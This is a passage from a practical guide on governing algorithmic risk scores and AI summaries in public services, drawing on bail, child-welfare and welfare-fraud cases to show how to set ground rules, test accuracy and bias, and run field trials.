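Rank is relevant to the position row. Morgan and colleagues cite a 2022 report on AI in the National Health Service, which found that few digital specialists held senior posts and that they were hard to retain, partly because their pay scale classed them as clerical staff. The analyst in a benefits office may know that most 17s are false flags, but that knowledge doesn't help unless the analyst takes part when managers set the rule. Morgan and colleagues prefer the phrase "team in the loop" because clinicians make and check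 high-stakes decisions together.

### Information, default or binding rule

Managers also have to choose how much force the rule has. It can treat the output as information only, leaving staff to decide for themselves. It can set a default result that applies unless someone overrides it. Or it can be binding, which leaves staff no discretion.

Allegheny County uses ground rules, experiments and validation in its child welfare screening office. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024) describes how the office worked until August 2016. Screeners could consult a family's records across many county systems, and the county expected them to, but it gave them little guidance on how the records should affect a decision and couldn't confirm that anyone had looked. Screeners also almost never learned what later happened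 to the families.

State law, which predates the tool, requires the county to investigate every allegation that meets the statutory definition of abuse, whatever the score. For the remaining referrals, which mostly allege neglect, the tool scores the risk of removal from 1 to 20. If the score is middling, the screener makes the decision unaided. If the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screen shows "High Risk Protocol" instead of the number. The county then investigates by default, and a supervisor must explicitly approve any decision to screen out. A low-risk protocol recommends screening out, but a screener can still start an investigation without anyone's approval.

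After the change, investigation rates rose mainly among the highest-scoring referrals, where the default usually applied. Screeners also became more alike in how they treated Black and white families, and racial gaps narrowed. Two of the three authors built the tool under contract to the county, and a before-and-after comparison can pick up other changes made at the same time. But the rise came where the default would be expected to produce one. Screeners also did not follow the default automatically. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite earlier research showing that when a technical glitch produced some incorrect scores, screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases.

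A change to Kentucky's bail rules gives a cleaner test of what a default adds. After an arrest, a court officer phones a judge, who decides within minutes whether the person must pay to leave jail. The officer calculates a risk score from a checklist and tells the judge the level: low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). Until June 2011, the level came with no recommendation. A state law then made release without money bail the default recommendation for everyone at low or moderate risk, while the scoring stayed the same. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

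*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) uses more than 130,000 bail decisions from 2011 to 2013 to compare low- and moderate-risk cases, which gained a recommendation, with high-risk cases, which did not. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%. Albright also measured the jump in decisions between risk scores of 13 and 14, on either side of the cut-off, before and after the law. For cases near the cut-off, the recommendation added 7.6 percentage points to a base of 16%. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may previously have skipped, and allowing for that lowers the estimate to 6.2 percentage points. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation shifts part of the blame from judges to the legislature if a released defendant commits a crime. The results fit that explanation but don't prove it.

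Other figures make the same reform look weak. In the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac report that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation, but it rose by only four, from 63% to 67%. The median judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of these defendants. The two sets of results are compatible, since Albright counts decisions not to demand money and Stevenson counts people who left jail, some of whom would have paid bail. Stevenson's 2018 study, which tracked bail decisions before and after the law, also found that its effects faded as judges returned to their old habits. A default that can be overridden with a few words can change many decisions and still fall far short of its intended effect, so managers should check whether it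 still has any effect a year or two later.

Judges also followed the recommendation unevenly. Release without money bail rose by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Albright traces most of the difference to judges who saw more Black defendants and responded less to the recommendation. Before the law, Black and white defendants at low and moderate risk had received similar treatment.

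The cut-off was a policy choice and could not be derived from the scores. About 90% of cases fell below 14 points, but defendants had been released without money bail in only 32% of cases. A legislature that wanted to preserve existing practice could have drawn the line below 4 points using the same scores.

For some low-level arrests, Kentucky went further and released people automatically without bail. Albright (2025) found in *No Money Bail, No Problems?* that the programme cut total hours in detention by 43%. Failures to appear in court rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. The state's Supreme Court expanded the programme in April 2020 to reduce the spread of COVID-19, which led to more releases before trial (Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, 2020). A binding rule can take effect quickly and apply evenly, but nobody handling a case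 can make an exception.

The benefits office can combine the three strengths in a single rule. Information alone suits an output that the office doesn't yet understand well. A default suits a step that is easy to reverse, such as reading a file. Binding rules are most defensible when they prohibit something to protect the applicant. A binding rule that refused every application with a score of 20 would result in solely automated decisions, which would trigger the Article 22C safeguards in the UK. It would also be a bad rule, judging by the office's own numbers.

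### The case for leaving it to professionals

Many frontline staff would object to such rules. They are trained to notice what is particular about a family or a claim, and people writing rules in advance can't anticipate a parent who drinks while breastfeeding or a custody arrangement that changes every week. *Using algorithmic decision tools in children's social care* (2019), a UK government blog post from Supporting Families, quotes with evident sympathy the Allegheny developers' statement that such tools "cannot and should not replace sound clinical judgment".

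Interviews with frontline officials give the objection some support. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) asked whether officials ignore algorithmic tools, defer to them or combine them with their own judgement. Snow calls the combination "artificing", after "satisficing", which means settling for an option that is good enough. The Living Library's digest of the study reports that artificing was the most common approach, followed by avoidance, and that deference was rare. If staff already use their judgement, it isn't clear why they need a rule.

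But few professionals would tell an interviewer that they just do what the computer suggests, and "combining" can cover very different practices. The Douglas County teams consulted the score and applied their own judgement, but when they disagreed with the score, they usually found a reason to discount it.

A stronger reason for shared rules is fairness between applicants. When officials read the same score differently, the result depends on which official handles the application. In Harris County, Texas, a federal judge found that judges departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. *Judging Risk*, an article in the *California Law Review*, explains that an appeals court upheld a ruling against the county's cash-bail system because individual decisions were arbitrary in practice. The case concerned the whole procedure, not only these departures, but it shows that discretion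 without shared rules can become a legal problem as well as a managerial one.

When people can decide for themselves what a score means, they can also use it only when it suits them. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large US criminal courts and found that they used risk scores strategically to manage competing institutional pressures. An official who may cite a score when it supports a refusal and ignore it otherwise can use the tool to justify decisions without being bound by it.

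The objection is right about what officials do with an output, but wrong about what the output means. How often an 18 is correct is a question of fact, so officials don't need their own opinions about it, just as they don't need their own opinions about benefit rates. What a particular applicant's circumstances require is often a matter of judgement. A good ground rule therefore fixes what the output means but gives the official some discretion over what to do next, with a recorded reason that takes more thought than "flight risk".

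### A specimen rule for the benefits office

The benefits office's flags are right one time in four on average. Suppose last year's checks broke down as follows.

| Score | Flagged applications | With a serious error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 700 | 105 | 15% |
| 18 | 600 | 120 | 20% |
| 19 | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| 20 | 300 | 155 | 52% |
| Total | 2,000 | 500 | 25% |

Refusing every flagged application would wrongly turn away at least 1,500 people. Refusing only those with a score of 20 would still turn away 145 people whose applications were sound. The real figures would be higher, because some serious errors disadvantage the applicant and should be corrected by paying them more.

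The rule might read:

> **Error score, 17 to 20**
>
> The score estimates how likely an application is to contain a serious error, in either direction. It does not measure honesty. One in four flagged applications contains a serious error, ranging from about one in seven at a score of 17 to about half at 20. Roughly one in 36 unflagged applications also contains one. The score leaves out phone calls and anything that arrived after the application. Read the file. If a document would settle a specific doubt, ask for it and tell the applicant what the doubt is. If you have no specific doubt, clear the flag; you do not need approval. Never refuse, reduce or stop a payment because of the score. Any such decision needs a reason that would stand without it. If the check would cause hardship, for example to someone facing eviction, decide the application first and check it afterwards. You may also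 check an application that has no flag. Record the document or fact you relied on; "looks fine" is not enough. Ask your team leader about a case that does not fit this rule, and tell the analyst if you think the score is wrong.

Without the need for a specific doubt, a flag alone would be enough for letters to go to 1,500 people a year whose applications have nothing wrong with them. The rule makes the check a default and the ban on refusals binding.

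The wording also affects how the office counts overrides. Officials who follow this rule will clear most flags, since three in four are false. If the office logged each cleared flag as an override, officials would appear to be breaking the rule when they were following it. The office should count only departures from the rule, such as paying an applicant before the check or opening an application that the tool didn't flag.

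### A rule for summaries and drafts

A rule for summaries has to specify which records the official opens, because a summary has no score levels to attach error rates to. Guidance of this kind seems scarce. Morgan and colleagues cite a survey of UK public sector professionals in which 22% were using generative AI but only 32% thought their workplace had clear guidance on it.

Requiring officials to open the source records in every case would be the safest rule, but it would probably be unworkable. Two extra minutes on each of 20,000 applications would add about 667 hours of work a year, more than the 500 hours the office spends checking flagged applications. The specimen requires officials to open the records only for decisions that could leave someone worse off.

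> **AI summaries and draft letters**
>
> A summary is a guide to the file, not evidence, and it may leave out something important. Before you refuse, reduce or stop a payment, open the application form, the latest income evidence, any medical evidence, every message from the applicant and any other document your reasons rely on, even if the summary does not mention them. Write your decision and your main reason in one sentence before you open the draft letter. Delete any reason in the draft that you cannot match to a document you have opened. On appeal, read the applicant's statement and the original documents before the earlier summary. Record which documents you opened, and send any important omission or invented fact to the analyst the same day.

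Under this rule, the official would find the omitted hospital stay from the earlier example, because they must open the medical evidence even if the summary doesn't mention it. They would still miss a document filed under the wrong name.

Douglas County used a similar order, in which teams held their discussion first and saw the score afterwards. This protects people's own judgement, but the teams there tended to defend the view they had already reached. That matters little with a draft letter, which is only meant to explain a decision the official has already made. It matters more with a score, and an office could reasonably try both orders.

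### Who writes the rules and when they change

The head of benefits should sign the rule on the score, because the threshold determines how many people with correct applications are inconvenienced to find one error. Kentucky's legislature made that kind of decision openly when it set its threshold at 14 points. The officials who check applications should draft the rule with the analyst who has the figures, an appeals officer who sees what goes wrong and a lawyer who knows which duties apply. Before the rule takes effect, two officials can apply it separately to the same 20 closed cases. If they would take different actions on a case, the group should check the wording before blaming either official.

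Staff also need somewhere to send objections. The Douglas County teams had many criticisms of their tool, some of them sound, but the transcripts mostly show them voicing these to one another. Two teams thought a past child death in the family should produce a high score, and one caseworker said the tool had a problem if it didn't, which somebody could have checked. Teams also had no scores for referrals that arrived after 5 pm. In the benefits office, any official could enter an objection in a shared log, and a named manager could have ten working days to post a reply that everyone could read. The rule would stand in the meantime, apart from the hardship override.

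Five conditions seemed to affect how Snow's interviewees used a tool, including whether they understood it, saw value in it and could change it. An office that buys its model from a vendor may be unable to change the model, but it can rewrite its own ground rule within a week.

Agencies normally revise these rules over time. Allegheny had no low-risk protocol until November 2018, when it began recommending no investigation if the highest score on a referral was below 10 and every child was over 11. In October 2019 it widened the protocol to scores of 12 or less with no child aged six or younger. A referral with a score of 11 and an eight-year-old child therefore had no default in September 2019 but a recommendation to screen out a few weeks later. The office needs to date each version of a rule and keep the old ones so that an appeals officer can tell which rule applied when a colleague made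 the decision.

The benefits office might review a new rule after three months and then once a year. It should review the rule sooner after a new threshold, a redesigned application form, a change in benefit law or a run of similar objections in the log. A model update is the most urgent reason for a review, because the figure "one time in four" applies to the old version. Until someone has measured the new version, the office should delete the figure from the rule and tell staff that it doesn't know how often a flag is right.

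## Testing the system before it touches real cases

A figure such as "one flag in four" has to come from testing. The office first states what it will use the output for. It then collects past cases whose correct answers it trusts, and writes down its measures and pass marks. It runs the system only after these steps, then records the results and decides whether to go ahead. The order matters because managers who see the results before choosing a measure can nearly always find one on which the system does well.

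### The intended use and the test cases

An aim like "reduce fraud" is too vague to test a tool against. The benefits office could write instead: "We use the score to pick applications for a 15-minute check before we decide them. These checks must find at least three times as many serious errors per hour as random checks." Frueh (2025), in *Improving How State and Local Governments Use AI*, reports similar advice from researchers who wrote guidance for US states and cities. They advise agencies to start with a problem, set criteria for judging whether AI helps with it, and then adopt, refine or abandon the tool. Frueh's cautionary example is Michigan, which wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment insurance fraud using a faulty algorithm with too little human oversight.

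A good test result also justifies using the system only for its stated purpose. For example, testing a score as a way of selecting files does not establish that it is sufficient grounds for stopping a payment.

Finding the test cases is harder because the office can't rely on its closed checks. Officials checked only the applications that the tool had flagged, and the records list any cases it missed as sound, so a test on those records would make the tool look more accurate than it is. The office needs a random sample of all applications, which officials check fully without seeing the score. Without that sample, its figure of 500 missed cases a year is a guess. A sample of 2,000 would take at least 500 hours to check and contain about 100 serious errors. If the tool flags 50 of those 100, its true detection rate probably lies between 40% and 60%, and halving that range would take four times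 as many files.

A second official should recheck some files without seeing the first official's answer. If the two disagree about whether an application contains a serious error, the test has no correct answer to compare the score with.

An office that buys a tool other offices already use still needs to test it. The College of Policing's *Validation and verification* requires police forces to test every machine-learning tool on their own data, however much it has been tested elsewhere. Vendors may not help much. Frueh describes how San José, California, struggled to get accuracy figures and training data details from some of its suppliers. But an office can run its own sample through a tool without knowing how the tool works. *Statement 26*, part of the Australian government's technical guidance on AI, asks agencies to document how many real-world cases they tested and why they chose them,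 and to check whether the results are statistically significant.

### Accuracy, false flags and missed cases

Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are right. The benefits office's tool correctly flags 500 applications and correctly leaves 17,500 unflagged, so its accuracy is 18,000 out of 20,000, or 90%. A tool that never flagged anything would be right about all 19,000 sound applications and score 95%.

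For this reason the College of Policing tells forces not to use accuracy when they are looking for rare events, and recommends precision and recall instead. Precision is the share of flagged cases in which something is wrong, which for the benefits office is 500 out of 2,000, or 25%. Recall is the share of cases with something wrong that the tool flags. It is 500 out of 1,000, or 50%, for the benefits office and zero for the tool that never flags anything.

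The office has to test both precision and recall, because it can improve either one by worsening the other. If it flagged only scores of 20, precision would rise to 52% but recall would fall to 15.5%. If it flagged everything, recall would be 100% and precision 5%. Applicants also have an interest in the chance that the tool flags a sound application, which is 1,500 out of 19,000, or about 8%.

How much each kind of error matters depends on its consequences. The College of Policing contrasts a missed case that leaves someone at risk of death with a false flag that sends anti-burglary leaflets to one extra postcode.

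### What a lower threshold would cost

Suppose the test shows that lowering the benefits office's threshold from 17 to 14 would increase the applications flagged each year from 2,000 to 5,000, and the serious errors caught from 500 to 750. The 3,000 extra checks would find 250 extra errors, so each extra error would take 12 checks, or three hours, to find. The average across all 5,000 checks is lower, at 6.7 checks per error, because it includes the 500 errors that the office already finds at a rate of one in every four checks. The table gives the same calculation for each part of the scale.

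| Score | Applications | Serious errors | Checks per error | Time per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 300 | 155 | 1.9 | 29 minutes |
| 19 | 400 | 120 | 3.3 | 50 minutes |
| 18 | 600 | 120 | 5 | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 17 | 700 | 105 | 6.7 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 14 to 16 | 3,000 | 250 | 12 | 3 hours |
| 1 to 13 | 15,000 | 250 | 60 | 15 hours |

The lower threshold needs 1,250 hours of checking a year instead of 500, and the extra 750 hours equal 107 seven-hour days. If the office can't spare those days, officials will have six minutes for each check instead of 15, and they will presumably find fewer errors than the table shows. Checking cases with scores from 14 to 16 still finds errors faster than checking at random, which would take 20 checks, or five hours, to find one. Even at the lower threshold, officials would miss 250 errors.

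Managers still have to judge whether finding one more error is worth three hours of an official's time. Each extra error found also means 11 more false flags, so 11 more people wait longer for money they are entitled to. If an official's hour costs £30 and the average serious error is worth £400, the lower threshold saves money, because each extra error costs £90 to find. But this calculation treats an unclaimed disability supplement as equal to an overpayment of the same size, and it leaves out the harm of a late rent payment. A manager can accept the arithmetic and still reject the lower threshold because they think delaying 11 households is worse than leaving one error in place.

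The office could also pay applicants with scores from 14 to 16 before checking them. Nobody would wait, but the office would have to recover some overpayments, which can be harder on people than a delay.

Whoever picks the threshold should choose it using one half of the sample and confirm the figures on the other half, because a threshold chosen for doing well on particular files will usually do a little worse on new ones.

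### Differences between groups: Amsterdam's Smart Check

Good overall figures can hide the fact that a tool works badly for some people. Few public bodies seem to have tested for this as thoroughly as Amsterdam, which began designing a welfare model called Smart Check in 2019.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes the city's attempt to build a fair AI model for screening welfare applications. The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file, and marked high scorers for investigation. Investigators could then demand bank statements, summon applicants to a meeting or visit them at home. More than half of the city's existing investigations of applications found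 nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the applications it investigated.

The city left gender, nationality and age out of the model, but other characteristics can correlate with these, so it tested the model's results for each group. It ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reinvestigated the ones the model marked, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' companion analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, gives four measures for the original model.

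| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of sound applications wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on three of the measures and against Dutch applicants on the second. Lighthouse Reports explains that such conflicts are unavoidable when the true rate of problem applications differs between groups. If the model flagged the same share of each group, and the same share of those flags were wrong, then the same share of each group would be wrongly flagged. But the group with a smaller share of sound applications would have a larger fraction of its sound applications flagged. Only a model that made no false flags could equalise all the measures, so a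 city has to choose. Amsterdam chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

By that measure, the original model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also measured its own caseworkers' errors, which public bodies rarely do. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. These results let the city compare the model with its actual caseworkers instead of assuming they were unbiased.

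To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among the problem applications, they gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to the rest, and they did the reverse among the sound ones. On retesting, the gap between the nationality groups almost disappeared. The city then stated in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the national Dutch Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and picked applications better than staff did.

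### What the live pilot showed

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people to investigation than before, and those investigations were barely more likely to find a problem.

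According to the city's more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts contradict each other on effectiveness. Lighthouse Reports gives more detail, but it relied on the city to run the analyses on the real data, and the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results.

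The accounts may be closer on bias than they look. For example, a model might wrongly flag 15% of 800 men and 18.3% of 800 women. Women would then be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the 3.3-point gap would have a margin of error of almost four points either way. A pilot of that size could show a worrying difference without ruling out chance.

Part of the failure was predictable. The city had trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, over half of them labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers marked only about 7% of people that way in practice. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold of 0.56 was too low for real applicants and the city could easily have raised it. It has no such simple explanation for the reversed bias. The labels were also doubtful because, as the city admitted, they depended on subjective interpretation.

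The original model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the reweighting widened that gap, a side effect the city didn't look for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that fixing the result for migrants as a whole could leave some of them, such as migrant women, worse off. An office can test more groups and combinations of groups, and Virginia ODGA's *AI Bias and Fairness Guidebook* includes a step for this. But finer divisions leave fewer cases in each group and produce more differences by chance. In the benefits office's sample of 2,000, a group that makes up a tenth of applicants would have only about ten serious errors. Some offices also don't hold the nationality or ethnicity data that such tests need. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), a study of a student finance agency whose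 risk profile contributed to indirect discrimination, offers a method for searching for differently treated groups without that data.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The team had wanted another 12 months to refine the model. The city council backed the decision in April 2024. The city estimated that the work had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

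Stopping was defensible, since the model had missed both of its goals according to the investigation, or one of them according to the city. The reason given is less convincing, because no sample, however large, can show with certainty that a model doesn't discriminate, and the caseworkers who took the job back had failed the same test. A pass mark set in advance, such as "no worse than caseworkers on any of these five groups", would have given the alderman a firmer basis for stopping or continuing.

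In March 2022 the city's Participation Council, which represented benefit recipients, called for an end to the project. It argued that profiling every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The developers dropped some variables in response, including age, but the Participation Council's main concern was whether the city should use such a tool at all, which no test could answer. That question belongs at the first step, when the office states the intended use. The elected city council heard about the pilot only in March 2023, when the city had been working on the model for years.

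### Stability: the same question, a different answer

A system can also pass an accuracy test while giving different answers to the same question. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured this with 1,200 questions that MPs put to the British prime minister between 1997 and 2008. OpenAI's now dated GPT-4o model assigned each question to one of 21 policy topics. Yorke compared its labels with those of human coders from the Comparative Agendas Project, which classifies political texts by topic.

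Yorke set up the task in eight ways an office might reasonably choose. The default gave the model full instructions and six worked examples, and asked for a label in a fixed format. The others shortened the instructions, left out the examples, asked for reasoning first (in two versions), added the historical period, added the MP's party, or let the model answer in free text. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But 24.3% of the questions got different labels depending on the setup. An office that compared only accuracy would have concluded that the setup didn't matter.

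Even an unchanged setup gave inconsistent answers. Yorke ran the default setup five times with the randomness setting at zero. On average, two runs disagreed on 2.78% of labels, and 65 questions changed label at least once.

Answers on which all the setups agree can still be wrong. The eight setups gave the same label to 908 questions, and 191 of those labels differed from the human ones. All eight use the same model, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If an office dropped the questions on which the setups disagreed, the default setup's measured accuracy would rise from 69.6% to 79.0%, though none of its labels would have changed. The test would also lose half of its questions about public lands, a topic on which the model did very badly. Readers of a test report should therefore ask how many cases the testers left out, and which ones.

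Many offices would like a person to check only the outputs the system is unsure about, and UK guidance describes that arrangement. Yorke tested a simple version that flagged every label for which the model's own probability score fell below 0.99. Yorke's most practical finding is that the rule's usefulness depended on the setup. Under the default, it flagged 36.0% of outputs, and the unflagged ones were 83.6% accurate, so the rule helped somewhat. Under one of the setups that asked for reasoning first, it flagged 0.9%, and the unflagged outputs were hardly more accurate than the whole set (68.7% against 68.5%). Across all eight setups, the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%, or from about 11 questions to about 490.

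So an office could add "explain your reasoning" to a prompt, leave its review rule unchanged, and find that almost no cases were sent to reviewers any more, which might look like an improvement. Yorke cautions that when reasoning comes first, the procedure may take its score from a point before the final answer, so the score may not measure confidence in the label. That limits what the result shows about AI models, but an office that copied the procedure would still see the same drop in cases sent for review.

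Whether the instability matters depends on how the results are used. The same five topics ranked highest under every setup, so any of them would give the same rough picture of what MPs asked about. But the two largest topics swapped places under three of the setups, and different setups could classify the same question differently. In 2006 an MP asked for help for women facing violence at home and described a refuge in financial crisis. The human coders and five setups filed the question under law and crime, while three setups filed it under social welfare. Both choices are reasonable, but a department that counted questions by topic to set its priorities would get different counts depending on the setup.

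The study covers one task and one model. Yorke lost the raw results of the original 17 setups when a cloud environment was deleted, and could analyse only the eight for which labels and scores survived. The repeat runs took place about five months after those of the eight setups, and the provider may have changed the model in the meantime, so the 2.78% is only a rough baseline for judging how much variation the choice of setup adds. The human labels are judgements too. An office cannot tell from this study how unstable its own system is, but it can find out with little effort by running the same sample several times and counting the outputs that change.

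### Who sets the pass mark

Official documents contain few pass marks for AI systems. Yorke read 37 documents, 19 from the UK and 18 from the EU, and found that both sets call for organisations to test AI outputs before use, monitor them and test again after changes. They mostly leave the choice of measures and acceptable results to the provider or the public body. The EU's AI Act, for instance, will require providers of high-risk systems to set metrics and thresholds in advance, but it doesn't specify any. A guide by several national audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times, but doesn't specify how much the answers may differ. Yorke coded the documents with AI assistance and checked every entry alone, so another reader might classify some passages differently.

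Leaving the choice of pass mark open makes sense because a tool that suggests leaflets and one that screens benefit claims need different standards. But it means that the office that wants the tool also sets the pass mark and runs the test.

The UK government's AI testing framework gives the most detailed advice on testing a system before use (Boban, 2025, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*). Boban wrote it with a working group of testers from several departments. Teams should write down target values at the start of a project, test more rigorously when the possible harm is greater, and test again whenever the model or its data changes. They should test the whole system as well as the model, including the override and the emergency stop. The test report ends with one of three recommendations: proceed, proceed with conditions, or not ready. If a difference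 between groups remains, someone must sign it off and give a reason.

Boban describes the framework as a living tool, not a rigid standard. Its numbers are examples, but they still need careful handling. One sample scorecard gives a pass for meeting a 90% accuracy target. The benefits office's tool would meet that target, but a tool that flagged nothing would score even higher. Yorke cites another illustrative threshold, under which reviewers must judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. If the benefits office applied this threshold to a tool that summarises 20,000 applications a year, the tool could pass while producing almost 4,000 unacceptable summaries. That error rate might be acceptable for a tool that suggests report headings, but not for one that summarises medical evidence.

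For summaries and drafts, a better benchmark is the work of the people who do the task now. The College of Policing suggests giving the same interview transcript to the tool and to an officer who regularly writes witness statements, then showing an expert both versions in random order. The tester repeats this with transcripts of varying difficulty and runs the tool several times on each. The benefits office could add a test for omissions. It would take 200 closed files, each containing one fact that determined the award, such as a stay in hospital, and count how often the tool and the officials leave that fact out. Another AI model can help mark large numbers of outputs, but the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, which reports on a pilot in Singapore, warns that automated judges need careful design and calibration against human judgement.

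### Recording the result and deciding

Yorke proposes a short record for each test. It would give the intended use, the exact version and setup of the model, the cases tested and left out, anything else nobody tested, the results, the review rule, the person responsible and the findings that would trigger action. Nobody has shown that such records improve decisions, but they take little work, and an appeals officer or auditor could use one years later. The results page for the benefits office might read as follows.

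| Measure | Pass mark, fixed beforehand | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags that find a serious error | At least 15% | 25% | Pass |
| Serious errors flagged | At least 45% | 50% (range 40% to 60%) | Pass, but uncertain |
| Sound applications wrongly flagged, by age | Gap of 3 points at most | 12% over 60, 7% under 60 | Fail |
| Files on the same side of the threshold when scored twice | At least 99% | 99.5% | Pass |
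| Summaries that omit the deciding fact | No more than officials omit | Tool 9 in 200, officials 6 in 200 | Fail |

The second row passes only if the office uses its best estimate, because the true figure could be as low as 40%. The office should decide in advance whether the estimate or the bottom of the range has to meet the pass mark. In the last row, a difference of three summaries in 200 could easily be due to chance. The office could test more files before rejecting the tool, provided it doesn't keep testing until the tool passes.

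The age gap is the serious problem. Its margin of error runs from about one point to nearly nine, so the gap is probably real and the recommendation should be "not ready". The analyst might find that the tool treats a missing payslip as suspicious, although many people over 60 have a pension and no payslip. After a fix, the office should repeat the test on new files and check every group, not only the one it tried to help. A correction for one group can make things worse for another, as Amsterdam found with parents.

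Once a version passes, the office should lock it. The College of Policing requires this before any trial in real work, because a tool that keeps changing is no longer the tool that passed. Developers can keep improving a copy, but each new version needs its own test. The office can then run a field trial of the locked version to find out what its staff do with the score.

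## Running a field trial with the staff who will use it

A test measures a system's outputs but not what officials decide to do with them. The benefits office's test suggested that a threshold of 14 would flag 750 serious errors a year, but it couldn't show how many of those errors officials would find. An official with only six minutes for each check may clear a file that needed a phone call.

Even good predictions can leave decisions almost unchanged. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States whose risk model was better than the screening teams' own decisions at predicting which children would later leave home. Teams that could see the score made only slightly different decisions from teams that could not, and the difference faded. The Douglas County transcripts showed that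 staff there mostly explained away the scores they disagreed with.

A field trial measures the system and its users together, and can also compare two rules for using the same system. Much of the best evidence comes from child protection in the United States, where several counties introduced risk scores in ways that let researchers make such comparisons.

### Trials in which the score made a difference

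*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. The trial gave supervisors a risk score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later maltreatment referrals fell, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

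The fall in referrals is encouraging but ambiguous. Referrals depend on people choosing to report a family, and neighbours and teachers have less reason to report parents whose child now lives with foster carers. More placements could therefore reduce referrals even if some placements were unnecessary.

In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) used hospital records instead. Their trial ran in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reports to investigate. For a random selection of households, they could open a score from 1 to 20 that predicted removal from home within two years. For the rest, they saw no score. Teams could choose whether to consult the score, and according to their notes they did so in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

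Children in the score group had 21% fewer injury-related hospital admissions. The teams investigated about the same share of reports in both groups, so the improvement seems to have come from choosing different children to investigate. With the score available, they investigated more of the children who came to harm and fewer of those in better health, but they did not investigate more children with high scores. The notes suggest that the teams chose differently because the score summarised the family's history, which left them more time to discuss what had changed in the family and what the new report alleged.

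The result is less certain than the headline figure makes it seem. The main measure, an index of six kinds of hospital visit, fell by 0.05 standard deviations. If the score had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in 22, which only just meets the usual threshold of one in 20. Grimon and Mills chose the six components before the trial, but not the index that combines them. The estimated fall in injury admissions has also changed since their earlier summary in the American Economic Association's *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services* (2024), a conference programme, which put it at 32%. Only about 170 of the children were Black, too few for firm conclusions about race. The trial is also part of a research programme co-led by Rhema Vaithianathan, who helped develop the tool.

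### Studies that found small effects

Douglas County, also in Colorado, introduced its tool in February 2019 through a year-long randomised trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. In the Centre's *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019), the tool's developers describe validating it before the trial against separate records of children who suffered severe, near-fatal or fatal incidents.

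Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman evaluated the trial independently, setting out to measure investigation decisions, repeat referrals, foster-care placements and the time each decision took. Grimon and Mills summarise the results as a small reduction in discussion time and some change in investigation rates. They add that disruption from COVID-19 and the method of randomisation left the trial too weak to detect effects on children's later outcomes. Grimon and Mills ran their own trial and have some interest in the contrast, but Eiermann and colleagues, who include all three evaluators, also describe the effects as modest. These results could mean that the score was useless or that the trial was too weak to detect its benefits.

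The county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied never ran a trial. After it launched its tool in December 2021, teams could display the score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones because of a limitation in the county's case management system. The researchers collected about 130,000 observations from October 2020 to September 2023, each covering one child on one referral. They conclude that the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk referrals and to send more of the cases they accepted to a less intrusive assessment. It did not increase investigations of high-risk referrals.

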